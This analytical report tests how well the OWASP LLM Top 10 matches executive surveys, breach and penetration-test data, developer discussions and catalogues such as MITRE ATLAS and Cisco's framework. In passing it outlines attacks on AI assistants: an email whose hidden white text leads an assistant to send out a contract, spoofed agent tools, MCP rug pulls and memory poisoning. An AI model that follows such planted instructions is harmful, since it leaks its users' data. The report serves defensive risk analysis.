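Executives in the Forum's survey now rank data leaks and attackers' use of AI highest. The OWASP LLM list has put prompt injection first in every edition, ahead of poisoning. Companies that build on language models usually rent or download a model that somebody else has trained. An outsider can often influence the resulting application by writing instructions in an email or a web page, which is far easier than corrupting the training data.

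The early studies surveyed people who worked with machine learning and the later ones mostly surveyed executives, so the studies don't form a continuous series. Executives might still fear poisoning if asked about it. The closest answer in the Forum's survey mentions "potential backdoors", but only as an example of a software supply chain risk.

### Worry and exposure

AI is the second most feared risk in Allianz's survey, but current insurance claims would not place it among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to an Allianz press release reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026).

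Allianz argues that the gap between worry and claims exists because the claims understate AI losses. Its *AI Risk* describes many cases in which AI probably contributed to a loss but nobody can prove it. For example, an insurer records a loss from a convincing phishing email as a cyber claim whether or not a language model wrote the email. Losses also tend to lag behind the adoption of a technology, and the survey was about the year ahead, while claims cover past losses.

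These are sensible points, but Allianz sells insurance and benefits if customers expect the wave of AI claims it predicts. As with OWASP's defence effect, a low count can't be evidence of a large hidden risk. Allianz could test its explanation by investigating a random sample of cyber claims to see how many involved AI.

Even a complete set of claims would be a poor check on the OWASP list, because the claims include losses that don't come from weaknesses in LLM applications. The examples that LiveNews.co.nz reproduces include vehicle accidents caused by allegedly defective AI safety systems, and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. By August 2026, investors had filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in the United States that year, compared with 16 in all of 2025.

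McKinsey found a similar gap between concern and reported incidents within one survey. More than 70% of organisations considered inaccuracy and cybersecurity highly relevant, but only about 8% reported an AI-related incident. This doesn't show that the concern is excessive, because it can be sensible to prepare for a risk before it has caused any harm. Companies may also fail to notice incidents, or may not count a wrong answer as one.

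Some of the evidence connects worry with experience. In the World Economic Forum survey, 73% of respondents said that they or someone in their network had been affected by cyber-enabled fraud in the past year, and chief executives ranked fraud first. But many respondents can know the same victim, so the figure is a better measure of how many people have heard of a case than of how common fraud is.

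Differences between countries are harder to explain by exposure. In Allianz Commercial's results, AI ranks first in Australia, Brazil and Colombia but eighth in France. French companies can buy much the same AI products as Australian ones, but they may use them less or worry more about other risks, since natural catastrophes and fire both rank in France's top three. National results can also rest on small samples, because Allianz's appendix includes any country with at least 15 respondents.

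A better test would record which AI risks each company feared and how it used AI, then track what went wrong at the same companies over the next two years. If companies feared the risks they were most exposed to, those that feared data leaks would have more of them than similar companies that did not, at least until their precautions took effect.

### Surveys as a guide to budgets

Executives' fears can affect what a company spends on security, even when those fears are mistaken. A CISO who wants to test the company's chatbots for leaks will get funding more easily from a chief executive who already worries about leaks. Executives' opinions may therefore be more useful than an accurate count of incidents for predicting what companies will buy.

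The Forum's results give this argument some support. The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in the 2025 survey to 64% in 2026, as concern about data leaks also grew. Executives may have acted on their concern, but new regulations or customers' questionnaires could also explain the rise. Having a process is also a modest commitment, since the 64% includes the 24% of organisations that review a tool only once.

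The Allianz figures on spending are less informative. Allianz Commercial asked 1,395 people how much their company would need to invest to protect itself against cyber incidents, "including increasing AI-driven threats"; 47% expected a moderate investment and 43% a high one. The question doesn't separate AI from the rest of cybersecurity, and "moderate" could mean very different sums to a bank and a small shop.

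How much companies worry about a particular risk is a poor guide to how much they will spend on it. McKinsey reports that companies lag in mitigating nearly every risk they consider relevant, with especially large gaps for intellectual property and personal privacy. The privacy gap is striking because exposure of personal data is the leading concern in the Forum's survey. It could mean that spending on privacy is about to rise, or that companies are reluctant to pay for privacy protections despite their concern.

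Executives' forecasts can also be badly wrong. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked again in 2026, only 14% reported that it had. Forecasts about jobs may be less reliable than security budget plans, which executives control more directly. Still, a survey firm that wants to show where budgets will go should ask how much each company plans to spend on each risk, then check a year later what it spent.

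### The OWASP ten in the surveys

Only four of OWASP's ten entries have a recognisable counterpart in these surveys: Sensitive Information Disclosure, Excessive Agency, Supply Chain and Misinformation. The other six have none: Prompt Injection, Data and Model Poisoning, Unbounded Consumption, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. The World Economic Forum mentions prompt injection in a passage about agents but did not offer it as an answer in its survey.

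This makes a rank correlation meaningless. The Forum's six answers on generative AI share two entries with the OWASP list, data leaks and supply chain, out of 14 distinct entries, an overlap of 0.14. The 15 risks offered by Tinkoff and colleagues share three entries with the OWASP list out of 22 distinct entries, also an overlap of 0.14.

The rankings usefully agree only on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which is first in the Forum's survey, second on the OWASP list and near the top of both the practitioners' vote and the incident ranking. The Forum's survey is stronger evidence than another OWASP vote would be, because the Forum questioned a different group of people almost a year before OWASP published its list. But many attacks can result in data leaks, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who fears prompt injection mainly for what it might reveal would also choose data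 leaks.

In the table, "broad answer" means one that could cover several OWASP entries without naming any of them.

| Survey | OWASP entries of 2026 and their position | High-ranking concerns that OWASP omits |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, generative AI, all respondents | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure, 1st (34%); LLM04 Supply Chain, below 2nd | Attackers' use of AI, 2nd (29%) |
| World Economic Forum, generative AI, chief executives | LLM02, 1st (30%); broad answer on technical security, 3rd (15%); LLM04, 6th (6%) | Attackers' use of AI, 2nd (28%); complexity of governance, 4th (13%) |
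| World Economic Forum, all cyber risks, chief executives | Broad answer "AI vulnerabilities", 2nd | Fraud and phishing, 1st |
| World Economic Forum, all cyber risks, CISOs | None in the top three | Ransomware, 1st; general supply chain disruption, 2nd |
| Allianz Commercial, all business risks | Broad answer "Artificial intelligence", 2nd (32%), with LLM07 Misinformation among its examples | Cyber incidents in general, 1st (42%); business interruption, 3rd (29%) |
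| McKinsey, relevant AI risks | LLM07, as "inaccuracy", 1st (74%); broad answer "cybersecurity", 2nd (72%) | None in the top two |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, risks that companies are mitigating | LLM02, LLM03 Excessive Agency and LLM07 appear, but not in order of concern | Not a ranking of concern; the answers include AI-driven social engineering and regulatory compliance |
| KPMG, in Cybersecurity Dive | Broad answer "cybersecurity", combined with employee misuse (44%) | Employee misuse |

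## What security companies' own data show

Security companies investigate break-ins, monitor customers' networks and test applications, so they see many cases that never reach a public database. Several publish their counts, but they count different things, such as breached organisations or flaws found in tests, so similar percentages may not be comparable.

### Breached organisations

Each year the Ponemon Institute interviews people at organisations that have had a data breach, and IBM analyses and publishes the results as the Cost of a Data Breach report. The current edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of them had a breach involving an AI model or application. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full report, gives the figure as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier.

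Every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so the 21% is not the risk for a typical company that uses AI. If 100 out of 1,000 companies had a breach and 21 of those breaches involved AI, the rate among all 1,000 would be 2.1%. The study also leaves out companies that were breached but never noticed. Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so different respondents could explain some of the rise from 13%.

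Most of the AI incidents began outside the model. The two most common types, at 27% each, were compromised connections to other software (APIs, applications or plug-ins) and badly configured cloud services. About 126 organisations (21% of 602) had AI incidents, so each type affected roughly 34.

Prompt injection was less common but more expensive, at an average of $5.89 million. Only model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost more ($6.07 million). Cloud misconfigurations cost $5.25 million and compromised connections $4.37 million. The average for prompt injection comes from fewer than 34 organisations. In a group of 30, replacing one $5 million breach with a $30 million one would raise the average by more than $0.8 million, more than the gap between prompt injection and cloud misconfigurations.

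IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls, which limit who can use an AI model and its data. Of all organisations in the study, 40% had these controls. Out of every 100 organisations, then, about 19 of the 60 without controls had an AI breach (32%), compared with about two of the 40 with them (4%).

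That eightfold difference probably overstates the effect of access controls. Someone whose AI system has just been breached is likely to conclude that its controls weren't "proper", and companies with good access controls tend to have other defences too. But companies that don't use AI would make the difference look smaller than it is, because they don't need the controls and can't have an AI breach.

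Incidents involving shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without the company's approval) rose from 20% to 43%. If 43% is a share of the organisations studied, such incidents were about twice as common as breaches of AI models and applications. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a share of security incidents, in which case it would not be comparable with the figure for those breaches.

Emerging Europe points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour. It also notes that the researchers extrapolated costs instead of taking them from financial records, and that they considered their sample biased towards organisations with mature security programmes.

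### Breach investigations and monitoring

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has a much larger sample, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost 100 contributors, including forensics firms, insurers and police forces, supplied the cases. Attackers most often got in by exploiting a software vulnerability (31%), followed by phishing (16%) and stolen credentials (13%). None of these routes is specific to AI applications.

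With so many cases, chance alone would shift a percentage by at most about 0.9 points. That margin doesn't cover bias in how cases are selected, and Verizon acknowledges that it uses a convenience sample, in which publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to appear than secret ones. Verizon also leaves unknown details out of its percentages. If investigators can't tell that an attacker got in through a hidden instruction, that prompt injection isn't counted.

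Most of what Verizon's report shows about risks from companies' own AI use comes from data loss prevention software, which detects staff sending company data to places the company doesn't trust. Among 4.28 million such events without malicious intent, unapproved AI was the third most common destination. Verizon also analysed 858,440 events involving generative AI tools, about a fifth of the total if they are part of the same 4.28 million. Staff uploaded source code most often, and 3.2% of the events involved research or technical documents.

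These events are policy violations, and the data may never have reached anyone who misused it. The count also leaves out companies without such software and anything an employee types into a personal phone.

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) overstates the data it announces. It says employees' use of unapproved AI "tripled to 45%", but in the report, 45% is the share of employees who use AI at least once every 15 days, whether or not the company has approved it. The share of AI users with non-corporate accounts fell from 72% to 67%. If those shares apply to regular users, about 30% of employees regularly use AI through a non-corporate account, up from 11%. That is still close to a threefold increase, but 30% is much lower than the announced 45%.

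### Penetration tests

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission and report the flaws they find. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* draws on work for more than 2,700 organisations by Cobalt, which sells these tests. Cobalt reports that 32% of the flaws in AI applications were high risk, compared with 12% of all flaws. Customers had fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI flaws.

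Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) breaks down the AI findings by type, using category names from the 2023 OWASP list. It gives percentages but no counts. The smallest set that would produce all of those percentages has 402 findings, and the last column shows the counts for a set of that size.

| Category | Share of AI findings | Share of these rated severe | Findings, if the total is 402 |
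|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% | 151, of which 52 severe |
| Insecure output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% | 41, of which 10 severe |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6.2% | 28% | 25, of which 7 severe |
| Excessive agency | 4% | 37.5% | 16, of which 6 severe |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% | 2, of which 1 severe |

The real total could be a larger number that gives the same percentages. But if it is 402, the "catastrophic" category that Cobalt warns about contains only two flaws, one of them severe. Excessive agency would have six severe flaws, and it would fall below prompt injection in severity if testers had rated one of them lower. Prompt injection's lead in frequency is too large for such small changes to affect.

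The 37.6% is a share of findings, not an incidence rate, so it rises if a tester records the same flaw several times. It also isn't an attack success rate, which would have to be given for a specific model and test date. The data leave out companies that don't buy tests and flaws that testers rarely get to look for, such as poisoned data in a model that somebody else trained.

OWASP's list may also have influenced the result. Security teams use it as a checklist when they test, according to Real Python, and testers find more of what they look for. Cobalt's four largest categories come in the same relative order as in OWASP's 2023 edition. This is weak evidence of influence, because the orders would match by chance one time in 24, and the 2023 order may have been a good description of what testers can exploit.

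Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low fix rate largely to problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix. IBM finds most causes of AI breaches in the surrounding systems. Both may be right, because testers attack the model when customers pay them to, while a criminal can use an exposed cloud account instead. Breached companies may also find it easier to recognise a bad cloud setting than a successful prompt injection.

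### What developers report

Developers often discuss a security problem in public long before it gets a CVE number, if it ever gets one. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026, first released in December 2025), Nguyen, Le and Babar collected 2.2 million discussions about AI projects from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Only about 1% contained an explicit security keyword, so they trained a small language model on 723 hand-labelled posts to find the others. This brought the total to 312,868 security discussions, of which only 320 had a link to a CVE number.

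They then drew a random sample, removed the 13.3% of posts that turned out not to concern security, and sorted the remaining 753 by hand. A post could fall into several groups:

| Problem | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Incompatible software, files or hardware | 34.5% |
| Unsafe or outdated dependencies | 24.0% |
| Flaws that let an attacker run code, and similar coding errors | 22.6% |
| Deployment and infrastructure | 21.7% |
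| Memory and resources | 17.9% |
| External services | 16.9% |
| Model output | 10.8% |
| Model input and prompts | 7.6% |
| Insecure communication | 6.2% |
| Data exposure | 6.0% |
| Data integrity | 3.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that existing frameworks, including the OWASP LLM list, overlook many common problems. Their main example is incompatibility, which counts as a security problem only under a broad definition that includes accidents affecting availability. In one of their cases, a program crashed because it didn't recognise a file type, which many security teams would call an ordinary bug.

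If incompatibility were excluded, unsafe dependencies would rank first, and OWASP covers those under Supply Chain. The researchers' other example is pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden code when a program opens the file. A malicious model file also fits under Supply Chain, so OWASP's list covers this risk, though in less detail.

The argument is stronger for deployment errors. In one discussion, developers warned that users of an image-generation tool had exposed more than 1,000 copies of it to the internet by blindly adding a start-up option. No entry on the LLM list clearly covers that mistake.

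The percentages are less representative than the size of the collection suggests. GitHub supplied about 97% of the security discussions but only 385 of the 753 sampled posts, so the combined figures heavily overrepresent Hugging Face. All the projects are open source, which leaves out the private chatbots that many companies run. One researcher initially sorted the posts and a colleague reviewed the categories, but they didn't measure how often two people would sort a post the same way.

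The study also found few solutions to problems specific to AI. The researchers recorded 164 mentions of model problems but only 33 of solutions, and 77 mentions of data problems but only six of solutions. This fits Cobalt's low fix rate, although the two measure different things.

### When the seller of a filter ranks the threats

A company that sells a filter for checking prompts before they reach a model might report that prompt injection is the leading threat to AI applications, citing the number of attacks its filter blocked. The company profits if readers believe the claim, but it may also have more data on attempted injections than anyone else.

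A count of blocked prompts can be badly wrong even if nobody cheats. Say the filter checks a million prompts, of which 1,000 are real injections. It catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless prompts:

| | Prompts | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real injections | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless prompts | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

The company could truthfully report that its filter blocked 10,890 suspected attacks, but only about 8% of them would be real. Many of the real ones could come from a single person running a script. The filter also can't detect a stolen password or an open cloud account, so its data can't show that prompt injection is more common than either.

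To make the finding credible, the company would have to publish how it defines an injection and how many prompts, customers and separate attackers are behind the total. It should also have outsiders check by hand a random sample of blocked prompts and a sample of those the filter let through. Calling injection the "leading" threat would also require comparable counts of other threats. Cobalt gave its test data to the Cyentia Institute for independent analysis, which is a good step, but outside analysts can't correct for which companies chose to buy tests.

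The most useful replication would use a different method and come from someone who doesn't sell filters. The data above replicate part of the claim. Prompt injection is by far the most common of the AI flaws that Cobalt names. In IBM's study it was expensive, but it wasn't one of the two most common types of AI incident. Problems with prompts and other model input appear in only 7.6% of the developers' posts. It would be fair to call prompt injection the flaw testers find most often in AI applications, but not the leading cause of AI breaches.

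The company's commercial interest is a reason to check its work, particularly what it chose to measure and publish. That interest doesn't prove the claim false, since the company would also make the claim if it were true. Rejecting every seller's findings would also mean discarding IBM's and Cobalt's data, and few organisations with nothing to sell can observe as many private systems.

### The OWASP ten in companies' data

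The next table compares the 2026 OWASP entries with these reports. The matches are approximate because none of the reports uses the 2026 definitions.

| Entry | What the data show | Support |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Cobalt: 37.6% of AI findings; IBM: second most expensive AI incident; Nguyen and colleagues: up to 7.6% of posts | Strong in tests, weaker elsewhere |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Cobalt: 6.2%; Nguyen and colleagues: 6.0%; IBM: model inversion, the most expensive AI incident | Moderate |
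| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Cobalt: 4%, often severe | Some, mainly for severity |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | Nguyen and colleagues: 24.0% for dependencies; IBM: compromised connections, 27% of AI incidents, in part | Strong |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Nguyen and colleagues: 3.7% for data integrity, in part | Weak |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Nguyen and colleagues: 17.9% for memory and resources, in part; Cobalt: model theft, very rare | Some |
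| LLM07 Misinformation | No matching category | None |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Cobalt includes leaked system prompts under information disclosure | Barely visible |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | No matching category | None |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Cobalt: 10.2%; Nguyen and colleagues: 10.8% for model output, in part | Moderate |

Improper Output Handling is much more prominent here than on the OWASP list, where it ranks last. It is Cobalt's second-largest named category, and the developers' posts include complaints about models writing insecure code, a problem OWASP added to this entry in 2026. Kendall's tau is 0.33 for the four entries that both Cobalt and OWASP rank separately, but random orderings would produce a value at least that high more than a third of the time.

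Misinformation could be common and still be missing from these data. Penetration testers look for flaws an attacker can exploit, and breach investigators look for stolen data, so neither would normally record a false answer. Vector and embedding weaknesses could be rare, or testers could be filing them under prompt injection.

The largest omissions from the OWASP LLM list are a lack of access controls, cloud misconfigurations and shadow AI. The list's Excessive Agency entry covers what a model may do, but not who may log in to it. OWASP covers much of the first two risks in its separate web list, where Broken Access Control ranks first and Security Misconfiguration second. A team that tests an AI application only against the LLM list could therefore miss the weaknesses behind many of the breaches IBM describes. Shadow AI falls outside both lists, which deal with software that a company builds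 or runs. A developer who pastes source code into a personal chatbot account can leak it even if every application the company has built is secure.

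## Catalogues that name risks without ranking them

Some publishers of AI risk documents don't rank the risks, because how much a risk matters depends on the system and what people use it for. A hospital that uses an image classifier to read scans should worry about altered images and hardly at all about hidden instructions in email. For a law firm with an AI email assistant, those priorities are nearly reversed, so any single ranking would mislead one of the two.

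Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) leave the ranking of risks to the reader in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They suggest that a company decide what to test based on its business priorities, risk tolerance, industry, legal duties and system design.

A catalogue can also include risks that a top ten has to leave out, such as persistent memory poisoning. Because it doesn't rank its entries, security vendors have less to argue over, though they can still lobby for the risks they favour to be included.

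Readers of an unranked catalogue must rank the risks themselves. A table of 170 attack techniques gives little help to a team with money for three controls. If the team picks three by instinct, it is in effect ranking by expert vote, as OWASP did, but probably with fewer voters. Readers can also mistake detail for importance. Cisco's framework has 25 subdivisions for harmful content and one for surveillance, but these counts reflect how finely Cisco divided each subject, not how much damage each does.

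### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS describes what attackers do to AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS is a matrix in which each column is a *tactic*, the attacker's goal at that stage, such as getting in or stealing data. The column lists *techniques* for achieving that goal. In ATLAS, the theft of the contract is a sequence of steps. The stranger's email provides initial access, the white text is a prompt injection, and the assistant's sending tool exfiltrates the document. This helps a defender see where to stop the attack, which a single OWASP entry does not.

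Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* data (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, according to CyberDefenders' glossary article *MITRE ATLAS*. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as poisoning the target model or training a substitute model to practise on. CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 170 techniques, evidently including sub-techniques, and 35 mitigations.

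MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. The combined number of techniques and sub-techniques then rose by about half in eight months, from 112 to 170. This doesn't necessarily mean that attackers were inventing techniques at that rate, because MITRE also had a lot of help and switched to monthly releases. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, for their part in a project that contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

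The nearest thing to a ranking in ATLAS is a maturity label on each technique. The lowest level, "Feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research setting. Above it are "Demonstrated" and then "Realized", which means that attackers have used the technique. Cunningham and Dotter present the label as a way to prioritise, and it does help a team that wants to deal with proven attacks first. But it measures the strength of the evidence, not the danger. "Acquire Public AI Artifacts", which includes downloading a public model, is Realized but harms nobody by itself, while an attack that is only Feasible could be disastrous.

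### The two NIST documents

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, is a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework. It lists 12 risks in alphabetical order:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities
- confabulation (false statements that a model presents with confidence)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
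- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes people trusting a system too much
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

NIST drew up the Profile with help from a public working group and attached suggested actions to the risks. The categories are very broad. "Information security" covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that criminals carry out with AI, which the World Economic Forum's survey treated separately. Chang and colleagues complain that NIST's approach suits an organisation's overall strategy but lacks the detail that security staff need for daily work. That seems right, though NIST wrote the Profile mainly for people who manage risk across an organisation.

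NIST's other document, AI 100-2, is a much more technical taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, compiled from the research literature. Its main families of attack are evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and model theft. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, privacy attacks recover information about that data, and model theft copies the model. NIST defines these attacks, gives countermeasures and states that its terminology isn't exhaustive.

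An attack can enter a research-based taxonomy as soon as somebody publishes a convincing experiment, years before it harms any company. But a crude attack that works every day may get hardly any space because researchers have little interest in it.

### Cisco's framework

Chang and colleagues divide attacks into 19 objectives (what the attacker wants), 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The impersonation objective, for example, includes "trusted agent spoofing". An attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's database tool but with a higher priority, so the company's agents send their queries to the malicious tool instead.

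The framework also covers harmful output, such as hate speech and unauthorised medical advice, because attackers often use a security flaw to obtain it. Cisco based the 25 content categories on a review of research, public datasets, standards and existing filters. Two other lists cover 14 threats to tool connections that use MCP and 22 threats to the AI supply chain. Both include severity levels, so Cisco does rank some of the threats it names.

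The report compares Cisco's framework with its rivals on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven, and no rival gets more than one. Cisco chose the dimensions, one of which is "unified integration", so this is weak evidence that its framework is better. At least one mark is also doubtful. The December 2025 report gives ATLAS a "no" for systems with several agents or tools, but that autumn MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents, which it developed with the security company Zenity.

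### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The Repository compiles risks from other catalogues. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The version that Lambros and Wilson cited had 777 risks.

The researchers began with 17,288 records from searches and experts. They screened 7,945 titles and abstracts, stopping when software that learns from a reviewer's choices indicated that further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts have since recommended 122 more, of which 31 qualified.

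Slattery and colleagues classify the risks by cause and by domain of harm. The first classification covers whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. The second has seven domains, such as privacy and security, misinformation, and socioeconomic damage, divided into 24 subdomains.

The researchers reached 1,725 by extracting every category and subcategory from every document, so the same risk, such as a leak of personal data, can appear many times under different names. They excluded 87 items from the cause classification because those items didn't meet their definition of a risk. One source, for instance, listed regulation without explaining how it was a risk.

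The Repository is most useful for finding gaps. In the project's 2024 work, the average framework reportedly covered 8 of 24 subdomains, and the range was 1 to 20. In the larger 2026 set, Slattery and colleagues single out two neglected subjects: risks from interactions between AI systems, which appear in 7% of frameworks (about five), and the welfare of AI systems, which appears in 3% (about two).

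Most of the ten risks on OWASP's list would fall into a single subdomain, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". Sensitive Information Disclosure belongs under privacy and Misinformation under false information. On this reading, the list covers about 3 of 24 subdomains, or 13%. Such low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, because a security list doesn't need to cover risks such as unemployment.

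### A crosswalk for three entries

To build a crosswalk, someone reads the definition of an OWASP entry, finds every item in the other catalogue that describes the same failure, and marks whether each item covers all or only part of the entry. They should then repeat the process starting from the other catalogue, because a match often holds in only one direction.

The table does this for three entries of the 2026 list. The ATLAS identifiers come from *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which compares frameworks for hosted models (models that customers use over the internet). The paper uses the 2025 OWASP list.

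| OWASP entry | MITRE ATLAS | NIST Generative AI Profile | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051); LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Information security, a much broader category | Direct injection (AITech-1.1); indirect injection (AITech-1.2); injection through images, audio or video (AITech-1.4); jailbreak (AITech-2.1) |
| LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | Denial of ML Service (AML.T0029); Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034); Exfiltration via ML Inference API (AML.T0024), in part | None | Disruption of availability (AITech-13.1); cost harvesting (AITech-13.2); model extraction (AITech-10.1), in part |
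| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | None for accidental errors | Confabulation; information integrity, in part | Hallucinations and misinformation (AISubtech-15.1.19); unauthorised financial, legal and medical advice (AISubtech-15.1.20 to 22), in part |

OWASP's *Prompt Injection* entry has two counterparts in ATLAS and four in Cisco's framework, which together contain 15 subtechniques. Cisco's framework may have more, because Invicti reports that the 2026 entry extends to injections that persist in an application's memory, which Cisco files under a separate objective, persistence. A company that tests just "direct prompt injection" from Cisco's framework would therefore cover only part of OWASP's entry.

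NIST's Profile has the opposite problem. Zhou and colleagues match its information security and data privacy risks to a group of OWASP entries that also includes Data and Model Poisoning and Excessive Agency, so a reader with an audit finding filed under "information security" can't tell which OWASP entry it concerns.

*Unbounded Consumption* has no NIST counterpart, because the Profile doesn't list the abuse of computing resources as a risk. An attack that knocks a service offline could arguably come under information security, but one that only runs up a bill fits none of the listed risks. Cisco's framework divides the entry between two objectives, with overload and cost under one and the copying of a model through mass queries under the other.

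*Misinformation* is the most revealing case. ATLAS describes attackers' actions, so it doesn't include false answers that nobody provoked. It does cover attackers who exploit false answers, for instance by publishing malware under a package name that models tend to invent. NIST, Cisco and the Repository all separate unintentional errors from deliberate deception. NIST uses the categories confabulation and information integrity, and Cisco uses misinformation and disinformation.

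OWASP's incident analysis lacked it, so deliberate deepfakes counted towards the same entry as honest errors.

### The official appendix and the trouble with numbers

An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps it to nine frameworks. Cyber Security News names eight of them: ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE from MITRE, the Generative AI Profile and AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, and OWASP's own lists on agents and data security. Cisco's framework isn't among the eight. OWASP published a separate mapping to industry frameworks on 1 September 2026.

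Entry numbers change between editions, which causes problems here too. pkgstats' *genai security crosswalk* describes a community project that maps the LLM list to 23 frameworks but uses the 2025 edition. A Cyber Security News article on the 2026 edition lists Unbounded Consumption as LLM10, its 2025 number.

Cisco's report also uses identifiers inconsistently. AITech-1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in the main text but goal manipulation in the appendix. The main text uses OB-005 for system manipulation and links it to Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, while the appendix uses it for persistence, an attacker's ability to keep a foothold. A compliance officer who looked up OB-005 in the appendix would wrongly link Article 15 to persistence.

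### What happens when researchers test the mappings

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the 2025 OWASP entries to CWE types. Prompt Injection matches five, including cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Sensitive Information Disclosure and System Prompt Leakage both match one type, CWE-200, and Misinformation matches none.

These matches are reasonable as analogies, since all five in the first group involve untrusted input that a program treats as instructions. But using them to count would give badly wrong results. Prompt Injection would be assigned every cross-site scripting record, nearly all of which have nothing to do with language models, and the two disclosure entries would always have the same score. Readers can use a crosswalk to find advice, but not to transfer a frequency or a rank from one document to another.

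In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested the mappings on a narrower subject, the MCP standard for connecting models to tools. They asked what an attacker could control in each component of the standard. They then checked each possible threat against both OWASP lists and ATT&CK, and marked it as covered, partly covered or new. They dropped threats that nobody had carried out in a laboratory or in practice, which left 38.

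Attempts to match a risk to a single catalogue entry often failed. In a "rug pull", a tool behaves well until a company has approved it and then changes. Shen and colleagues found that this fits several entries on OWASP's agentic list, but none precisely. In ATT&CK, a tool description with hidden instructions would have to go under supply chain compromise, although it works quite differently. The difference matters in practice because checking a supplier's software for tampering won't reveal a sentence in a tool's description that misleads the model.

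The study is less convincing as proof that existing catalogues miss these threats. Its systematic comparison used MITRE's ATT&CK, which was written for ordinary networks, and left out ATLAS, its counterpart for AI. Some of the 38 threats came from the OWASP lists, so mapping them back to OWASP is bound to succeed and doesn't independently confirm either document.

Zhou and colleagues defined six things that the users and providers of a hosted model need to protect, including the confidentiality of the model and of customers' data, the model's behaviour, and the integrity and cost of the service. They then checked seven groups of standards and laws to see which of the six each group covers, and cited the clauses behind each rating.

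No framework requires that customers be able to verify which model answered a request or how many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) it used, and this is the main gap in all of them. OWASP's supply chain entry covers a malicious model file but not a provider that sells access to one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which commercial services deviated from the models they advertised.

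Their comparison also has gaps. Its account of OWASP's coverage leaves out three of the ten 2025 entries: Improper Output Handling, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Misinformation. The researchers excluded from the start false answers that involve no attacker. They had a second person check a quarter of their coding of research papers, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.71 to 0.94), but they report no such check for their ratings of frameworks.

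A more careful kind of crosswalk states how good each match is. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for an AI auditing company, match leaks of personal data to seven frameworks and call four matches exact, two close and one narrow. But one "exact" match is to the Repository's privacy subdomain, which is clearly broader because it also covers lost trade secrets and correct guesses about a person. The company has since widened and renamed its own category, so all seven matches should be rechecked.

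### Have the catalogues converged?

Many of the documents are mapped to one another, which suggests that the field has partly settled on OWASP, MITRE and NIST. Cisco, Zhou's group at Peking University and Shen's group all used documents from those three publishers as their main points of comparison. A security team that knows all three can follow most discussions of AI risk.

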